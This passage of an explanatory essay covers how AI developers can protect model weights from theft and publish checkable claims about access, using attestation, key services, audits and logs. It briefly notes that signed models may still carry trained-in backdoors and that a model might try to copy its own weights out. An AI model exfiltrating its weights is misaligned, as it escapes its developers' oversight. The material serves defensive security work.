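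Frequent software changes cause another problem. Outsiders have months between ceremonies to examine the code that the DNSSEC root's operators use, but the software that runs AI models changes much faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports measurements collected over several weeks using two versions of one serving program, plus a standard and a modified version of another. Any new version could contain a fault or hidden function that lets the weights out, so an auditor could vouch for little of the code running three months after an audit.

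Evidence that arrives after a theft is also much less useful for weights than for keys. If an audit finds in December that somebody copied an intermediate key in March, the CA can still revoke the certificate. A developer that made the same discovery about its weights would learn how the loss happened but could not limit it.

The theft might also leave no trace unless the developer's own systems recorded the copying. Copying a weight file does not change it, and the thief can use the copy privately, whereas DigiNotar's attackers had to present their fraudulent certificates to browsers.

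### Why signing a model does not help

A developer can sign a model file much as a CA signs a certificate. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed claims about a model's training data, code and settings to the digest of the file. Before using the model, a customer's software would check that the claims belong to the exact file it had downloaded.

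Signing the weights protects customers from altered files. It doesn't show who has a copy, because a perfect copy has the same digest. In the toy version of RSA, if the digest of the weights is 4, the developer's signature is 16. A thief's copy also has the digest 4, so the same signature is valid for it. A statement such as "We cryptographically sign all our models" would therefore not help someone worried about theft.

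A valid signature also does not show that the model is safe to use. Tan and colleagues point out that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that somebody trained into the model before the developer signed it.

### How long a theft would take

A 4,096-bit RSA key takes up about 512 bytes, so it could leave a network in a fraction of a second. Weights take longer, and the developer can slow their transfer further by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them.

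Asad and Grunseid ran a model with about 229 billion weights on eight B200s. Handling 128 requests at once, it produced roughly 6,000 tokens a second. Suppose that:

- each weight takes up four bits, which makes the file about 115 gigabytes;
- a token is about four bytes of text;
- hardware limits the server's outgoing data to what those answers need, or 24,000 bytes a second.

A thief who took over the whole connection would need 115 billion ÷ 24,000, or about 4.8 million seconds (55 days), to send out the file. Customers would get no answers during that time. Using only 1% of the connection to avoid attention would take about 15 years.

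However, the limit has to cover all the servers together. If the developer runs 100 servers, each with its own limit, a thief who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about 13 hours. A limit works best for a model with few users, such as one a company keeps for its own research, because the legitimate answers from a popular public model may add up to the size of the weights within hours.

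Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make such limits central to their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They would keep the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building, with hardware that caps outgoing data. The cap would work even if nobody noticed the attempted theft. They have not yet set a figure for it. They acknowledge that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and suggest removing the model's reasoning text before sending its answers out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

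Size does little to stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building, since 115 gigabytes fits on a USB stick. Under the draft standard, staff would have to use encrypted disks to move anything larger than the cap, so the developer would also need to account for those disks and the people carrying them.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

A developer can reduce part of this problem to guarding a key. The developer encrypts the weight file with a random data key, and an HSM encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that stays in the HSM. Ordinary cloud storage can hold the encrypted file and the encrypted data key. A key management service, the software in front of the HSM, controls which machines can have the data key decrypted.

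Those machines need a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, including its operating system. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The developer puts the measurements of approved programs in the key service's release policy. With the additions needed for accelerators, the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works like this:

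1. The host machine starts the program in the TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The program requests remote attestation. The hardware returns a document containing the measurement and the fresh public key, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider vouches for.
3. The program sends the key service this document and the encrypted data key.
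4. The service checks the hardware's signature and looks for the measurement in its policy.
5. If both checks succeed, the HSM decrypts the data key. The service encrypts it again with the fresh public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.
7. The program sends the weights over an encrypted link to the accelerators, which have supplied attestations of their own.

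The host machine relays the messages but cannot read the data key. It also cannot substitute its own public key, because the hardware's signature covers the public key in the document. If an administrator starts a modified program that saves the weights to disk, the policy will not include that program's measurement, and the service will refuse to release the data key.

The developer could now apply many of a CA's methods to the wrapping key, including a witnessed ceremony and a log of every use. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine has to load the weights. But changing the wrapping key would not protect an encrypted file that a thief had already copied, because they could keep it until they got the old key or found a way to break the encryption.

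Custody also depends on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it:

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Simple, and may already support attestation | Whoever controls the developer's cloud account, or the provider itself, could change the policy |
| The developer's own machine | Removes the cloud account's power over the policy | The developer must build a secure service and check attestations correctly |
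| Inside the TEE | The wrapping key never leaves the protected environment | Some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key |

The first is the most convenient. The last is suited to defending against the strongest attackers, but it has no separate HSM for an auditor to visit and seal.

### RAND's security levels

RAND graded defences for model weights by the attackers they should withstand. Its 2024 report identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

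| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Where confidential computing (running software in attested TEEs) is available, RAND strongly recommends it for SL4 and SL5. The TEE must resist physical attacks, and the wrapping key must be created inside it and stay there. Someone must also specify, audit and sign the code in advance. In effect, this requires the third arrangement in the table of locations.

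Thiergart and colleagues are part of a task force that aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They describe the attacker SL5 is meant to withstand as comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. The task force started with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as new buildings and chips. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

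### The hardware and its cost

The main cloud companies already offer TEEs, and NVIDIA's recent accelerators have a confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid tested this mode on B200s in a server with Intel processors, running each workload with and without protection:

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, standard software | 34–39% |
| One accelerator, modified software | Under 1% |
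| Large model on four accelerators, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight accelerators, long answers | About 3% |
| Large model on eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown came from communication between the main processor and the accelerator. In confidential mode, each command sent to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer. One program sent about 185 commands per output step, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling commands together and copying results in the background removed nearly all of this delay. The remaining slowdown came mainly from encrypting traffic between accelerators, which software cannot remove.

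Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent results are useful. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured speed losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's older H100, which shrank as the machine handled more work at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Lost speed therefore seems a weak reason to leave a model that answers customers unprotected, but it is a stronger reason in training, where a 10–13% loss on a $200 million run could cost $20–26 million in extra machine time.

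All these figures measure speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked and did not test whether an attacker could get past it. They also did not measure how long attestation takes.

AI developers have written more about designs than about their own use of them. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design and does not commit Anthropic to running Claude this way. In a May 2024 post, OpenAI argued for accelerators that could keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, but presented this as a research direction.

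### Attacks on the hardware

The key service relies on the hardware's signed report of what software a computer is running. An attacker who extracts the hardware's signing key can forge a report that a computer they control is running approved software, and the service will send that computer the data key. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to current server processors could extract such signing keys.

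The TEE is supposed to keep out cloud staff, who have physical access to the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, including the B200, also rely on the main processor's TEE for some of their protection, so a flaw in another company's chip could expose the weights.

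A developer can reduce the risk by releasing the key only to particular machines in guarded rooms, but then depends again on the locks, cameras and trusted staff that attestation was meant to make less important. Attestation is still useful against an intruder who has taken over a server remotely, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

The developer also needs to fix known flaws in approved programs promptly and remove the old versions from the policy. If an old version remains approved, an attacker can start it, obtain the weights as the policy allows, and use the flaw to copy them out.

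### People who can change the approved software

An insider who can edit the release policy may not need to attack the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone able to edit this policy can "technically decrypt" the model. An engineer with this ability could approve a program that copies the weights, and the attestation would still be accurate. A count of the people who can read the weights should therefore include those who can edit the policy and anyone who could reset their passwords.

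Reviewing the source code does not solve this, because someone could alter the program while converting it to machine code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which separate parties convert the same source code and check that the results are identical. A reviewer can then connect the measurement in the policy, or in a public log of approved software, to code that people have read.

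Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve operations on weights, at least one of them from the most closely vetted group of staff. They would enforce this with cryptography or approval software. They also warn that a compromised host could combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into one that leaks the weights. One proposed defence, still at the research stage, is to make the accelerator accept operations only in an approved order.

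AI models can be insiders too. The draft standard counts a model that tries to copy its own weights out as a threat, but leaves specific defences to a later version.

### Researchers who need the weights

Answering customers' queries is the easiest use to protect, because one program can keep doing the same job. Training a model, adjusting it and studying its internal workings all require closer access. A researcher might change a program, look at the result and change it again within minutes. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this inside their enclaves and require all code to be tested and signed before it ran there. Confidential mode also switches off some tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

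These restrictions would probably slow research, and a company racing its competitors has reason to grant exceptions. The slowdown can be partly avoided because, as RAND observes, most uses do not need free access to the full weights. A developer could give researchers an interface that returns particular measurements but never the whole file. The draft standard also lets researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves while the sensitive model answers requests from inside.

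Even so, copies left over from training can undo this protection. To avoid this, the developer can train on well-protected machines and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, or train in a TEE and accept the loss of speed. If a backup survives elsewhere, the key service will have no record of anyone reading it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become rarer. A developer could therefore follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's recommendations on every customer-facing server and still have the same weights on a laptop.

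## Drafting a weight-access claim that outsiders can check

A developer could publish the sentence "Access to our weights is strictly limited" without quite lying even if a forgotten copy of its model were on a researcher's laptop, because the sentence does not give the limit. Formal commitments are often little better. From 2023, sixteen companies promised the White House, among other things, to protect their unreleased weights and to limit access to staff who need it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the companies' publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that they had kept their promises. The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on weight security, where 11 of them scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some of these companies may have good controls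 that they haven't made public, and others largely don't develop models.

A longer claim isn't necessarily easier to check. One company committed in its safety framework to controls that would make it "extremely difficult" for non-state actors to steal its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 0% for quantitative security thresholds because it contained none.

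### An invented developer

The company and all the figures in this example are invented. The company runs one frontier model, Model A, on 4,000 servers, with 3,000 at its own site and 1,000 at a cloud host. The weights fill one terabyte, and each server holds a complete copy in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. On disk, the weights are encrypted. A key service, whose HSM holds the wrapping key, unlocks them only for servers that prove by remote attestation that they are running a program on an approved list.

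Three employees and two outsiders control the key service's settings, and any three of the five can make a change. Servers restart at all hours, so these five people play no part in starting them. The company needs three of them to add a program to the list, replace a holder or change the threshold.

### Rewriting the sentence

"Our weights" could mean only the model that customers use today, or it could also include copies saved during training and versions compressed to run faster, most of which would be useful to a thief. The company therefore defines Model A as one file with a published digest, plus the saved copies it came from and every file that anyone makes from it by further training or compression.

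If a file turns up on a criminal forum, the published digest lets anyone who downloads it check whether it is Model A, although a thief can prevent this by changing a single weight. A digest can also tie other evidence to the right model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which protected hardware runs an auditor's tests and publishes signed digests of the weights and the test code.

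Next the company has to list the copies of the weights. It has one encrypted file at each of its two sites, two encrypted backups and up to 4,000 unencrypted copies in memory. Any cap on outgoing traffic has to cover both sites together. Fewer locations are easier to defend and inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights at a small number of physical sites, with security against insiders that another party can verify.

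Listing the people is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams help to build it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team watch how they use it. The invented company finds 12 people who need access, all researchers who study the model's inner workings on a separate cluster. If it counts everyone who *could* read the weights, as Mozilla's rule about capability would require, it has to add nine administrators who could reset a researcher's password and log in, for a total of 21. Another 18 engineers at the host can touch the servers, and might get at the weights if they could defeat the chips' protection.

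The company also discovers that its 3-of-5 rule lets the three employees approve a change even if both outsiders object. It could raise the threshold to four, or keep it at three and require at least one of the three approvers to be an outsider. If each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the company would be unable to act about one time in 117 under the original rule, one in 12 under a 4-of-5 rule, and one in 63 under the rule requiring an outsider. It chooses to require an outsider.

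The sentence still needs dates, because an undated claim can never be clearly false, and it needs exceptions. Companies tend to leave exceptions out because they look bad, but without them the first emergency would make the claim false and give the company a reason to hide what happened.

The result is longer than the original:

> Model A is the weight file whose digest we published on 9 November 2026, the saved copies it came from, and every file anyone makes from it by further training or compression. From 1 January to 31 March 2027, (1) unencrypted copies existed only in the memory of at most 4,000 servers at two sites, and on one research cluster at our own site; (2) the key service unlocked the weights only for programs on our published list; (3) nobody changed that list, the key holders or the threshold without the approval of three holders, including at least one outsider; and (4)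 21 people, 12 researchers and 9 administrators, could read the weights without anyone's help. As an exception, two engineers at our host used emergency access for three hours on 11 February. This statement does not cover attacks on the chips that protect the servers' memory, or copies made before we first encrypted the weights on 9 November 2026. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we add a site or host.

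Someone could now prove the company wrong by finding a 22nd account or a key release to a program that was not on the list. The fourth point is embarrassing, and the company might well decide to require two administrators for a password reset before publishing the number.

### Producing the evidence

To judge the quarterly statement, readers also need the rules the company is supposed to follow, published in a standing document like a CA's practice statement. The document would set out the holders' duties, the roles that can read the weights, the host's obligations and the procedure for emergencies, with a dated list of changes. A CA that breaks the rules in its practice statement has to revoke certificates. The company has no certificates to revoke, but its contracts could let customers leave without penalty if it breaks the rules or lets the quarterly statement lapse.

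**An outside auditor watches the HSM generate the wrapping key** and signs a report, as at a CA's root ceremony. This comes late for Model A, because unencrypted copies existed for months beforehand. It would be much more useful for the company's next model if staff generated the key before training began and encrypted every saved copy from the first day.

**Holders approve changes in a public ceremony.** Once a month they meet on camera, and each signs the new version of the approved list with their own key. Anyone can check these signatures against the holders' published public keys, and an outside holder can object in public if their name appears on a list they never signed. Because security fixes can't always wait for the monthly meeting, staff can remove a dangerous program at once, which cannot release the weights to anyone new. Adding its replacement takes three holders, who can meet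 by video within hours, and the company publishes how often it has made these urgent additions.

Outside holders add little assurance if they sign a list of digests they don't understand. They need a report from somebody who has read the code and confirmed that it produces the program on the list. They also need to know about the research cluster, because management could order a researcher to copy the weights from there and encrypt them under a different key. The outsiders can refuse a change to the key service, but they can't prevent that copy and might never hear of it. The company could close this gap by putting the cluster under the approved list too, but this would slow the researchers' work.

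**Committing to records outside the company's control** The company and the host both send their access records to a log arranged as a Merkle tree, like the logs used for certificates. The host writes to it directly, so the company cannot edit the host's entries first. Every day the company publishes the tree head and sends it to the outside holders, while the entries stay private.

A digest can reveal a short entry. If an entry reads "Emergency access, 11 February, 2 people", an outsider could guess the wording, compute the digest for every number from 0 to 50 and see which one matches. Cryptographers prevent this with a commitment, in which the software mixes the entry with a random number before computing the digest. The result reveals nothing about the entry, but the company cannot later pass off a different entry as the original. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes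 commitments as a way to hold a company to the model that passed its audit while keeping the model private.

**The company should commission a yearly audit that includes the host.** The auditor compares the logs with the accounts at both sites. Software can check every key release in the year, but physical inspection depends on samples. If somebody had tampered with 10 of the host's 1,000 servers, an auditor who opened 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and would have to open about 258 for a 95% chance. The company's contract with the host has to permit the audit, and hosts may resist.

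**The company reports breaches by a deadline.** It promises a public notice within 72 hours and a full report within 14 days, as CAs do. The clock starts when any employee, holder or host engineer first has reason to suspect that someone copied the weights, so managers cannot choose when it starts. The host must pass on its own suspicions within 24 hours.

### What each claim rests on

| Claim | Evidence | Who can check | Practice it copies | How a false claim would come to light |
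|---|---|---|---|---|
| These are our rules, and these are the changes | Dated versions of the document | Anyone | A CA's practice statement | A reader compares versions, or the auditor finds staff doing something else |
| The HSM created the wrapping key, and it started with no outside copies | Script, video and signed report | A witness | Root key ceremony | The witness refuses to sign, or a later viewer spots a missed step |
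| Three holders, including an outsider, approved each change to the list | Holders' signatures and video | Anyone | DNSSEC root ceremonies | An outside holder denies having signed |
| The weights were unlocked only for listed programs | Attestation records and key releases | An auditor | Public log of approved software | The log contains an unlisted program |
| Nobody has altered old access records | Daily tree heads and consistency proofs | Anyone | Certificate Transparency | A new tree head does not fit an old one |
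| Twenty-one people could read the weights unaided | Account lists and logs from both sites | An auditor | Yearly WebTrust audit | The auditor or an employee finds another account |
| We report suspected theft within 72 hours | Reports with timelines | Anyone, but only after the theft becomes known | CA incident reports | The police, the host or a journalist discovers the theft first |
| No copy was ever taken | None that is sufficient | Nobody | None | A copy turns up, which may never happen |

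The company should not make the last claim. An auditor could report that the logs contain no unexplained copying since 9 November 2026, which might reassure readers somewhat, but the logs cannot cover the months before encryption or a copy that the software failed to record. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states might check each other's promises, lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties.

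The fifth claim is weaker than it looks. The proof consists of digests, so anyone can verify that the company has not changed or deleted earlier log entries, but only someone with the records can tell whether the entries were true when the company wrote them.

### Where published proposals agree and clash

Several groups' proposals for checking AI developers' security overlap with this scheme. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, also relies on joint approval. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and auditing protocols seventh. Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test what a company does as well as read its documents, and think software could soon automate part of this, including checks on access controls for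 weights. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they acknowledge that the recommendations could expand its market. Independent reviewers examined the paper with that in mind.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that publication can achieve as much as this scheme requires. They argue that many important details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. The table partly supports them. Outsiders can check the rules, the signatures and the growth of the log on their own, but they need an auditor to confirm the number of people with access, which is probably what they most want to know.

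Their second objection is more serious. An audit of a developer's best-protected model can be correct and still mislead, because developers usually have many models, including internal versions, special versions for customers and sometimes copies in a customer's own data centre. The invented company has only one model, so the example avoids this problem. A real developer could publish an accurate statement about Model A while its more capable successor was stored on an unprotected research cluster. The statement should therefore also name the models it leaves out, or at least give their number.

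Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and would have it expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. The quarterly statement does this when the company adds a site or host, but the yearly audit behind it does not. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | When it could be ready |
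|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious gaps in one system; relies heavily on the company's word | Now |
| 2 | Months | Carelessness, and differences between policy and practice in the areas sampled | 2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The invented company's audit would be roughly at level 2, so it would rely on managers not trying to deceive the auditor. The tamper-evident log comes from level 4, where several independent teams would also inspect sites at short notice and staff could earn rewards for reporting theft. From level 3 up, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor, a safeguard CAs have never had.

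The monthly ceremony conflicts with the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which bans cameras and microphones from any room where staff can reach protected weights, since an attacker could take over the equipment. The draft also lets the company's chief security officer or a site manager certify that the building meets the standard. Outsiders could then neither see the room nor get an independent opinion of it. The company could hold the ceremony elsewhere and have staff carry the signed list to the key service. This seems a sensible compromise, but viewers would no longer see anyone load the list.

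Other proposals give outsiders more power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and the developer cannot deploy or transfer the model until an oversight body, or several parties together, releases the key. The two outsiders in the invented company can refuse a new program but cannot switch off the one already running, and the arrangement they protect is one the company chose. A developer would accept that arrangement much more readily than model locking, but a government that distrusted the developer would probably find it inadequate.

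The scheme also neglects people who might speak up. If an executive ordered a secret copy of the weights, the researcher who had to make it might be the only witness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six ways in which states could check that others were following rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on chips or on devices attached to them, and could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, although they work less well if few people know the secret or those who know it are loyal. A developer could adopt one cheaply by letting staff and host engineers report directly to the auditor and protecting them when they do.

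Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model inside itself, like an HSM for weights. With such a device, the company could replace its claim about 21 people with something closer to a CA's claim about its root key. They think the full device is probably several years away, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance alone. Until then the company also depends on its chip maker, because by default the hardware vendor manages the keys in today's protected processors.

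### Cost, secrecy and theatre

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Continuous work at the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures cover safety as well as security, so an audit of weight access alone might be cheaper. For comparison, $1 million is about half a percent of the nearly $200 million that RAND reported for training Gemini Ultra. Monthly ceremonies with eight people, each taking half a day, would use 48 working days a year. Delay is a bigger problem than staff time or audit fees, because a developer that changes its software every week won't want to wait for a holder who is travelling.

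Secrecy is a better objection, but as with a CA's practice statement, it is a stronger reason to withhold the nine administrators' names than their number. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Gekker and colleagues accept that auditors need strict rules on confidential material, but do not want companies to use confidentiality to veto what auditors examine.

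Checking can itself create risks, as Baker and colleagues point out for agreements between states. An auditor who could read the weights would become the twenty-second person with access. The company should therefore show auditors its logs, accounts and configurations, and let them compute the file's digest on the company's machines without taking anything away.

The ceremony could mislead viewers, which matters more than its cost. They would see people carefully checking signatures and might conclude that the weights were safe, while 4,000 unencrypted copies were running in two other buildings. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may learn to satisfy the assessment instead of improving their defences, and a filmed event is especially easy to rehearse. The company could start each session by reading out what the ceremony does not cover, including the research cluster. It could also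 test its witnesses by occasionally showing them a list with one wrong digest and recording whether anyone objected. If nobody did, the company should publish that result too, because it would mean the ceremony was mostly for show.

### Where to start

A developer could publish its rules and the first quarterly statement within a few weeks, without buying any equipment. Most of the work would be finding out who can read the weights, which the developer needs to know anyway. The first count may be uncomfortably high, but publishing it with a plan to reduce it is better than waiting for it to fall.

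The second step is to start sending daily tree heads to an outside party. This is more urgent than the other steps because no one can create a trustworthy record months after the events, as DigiNotar and Microsoft both discovered. The log can begin with only the key releases and the list of people with access.

Third, the developer should extend an audit it already pays for to cover the accounts and machines at its cloud host. This change may have to wait until the hosting contract comes up for renewal. The outside key holders and the public ceremony can come later, ideally in time for a new model whose weights nobody has copied yet.
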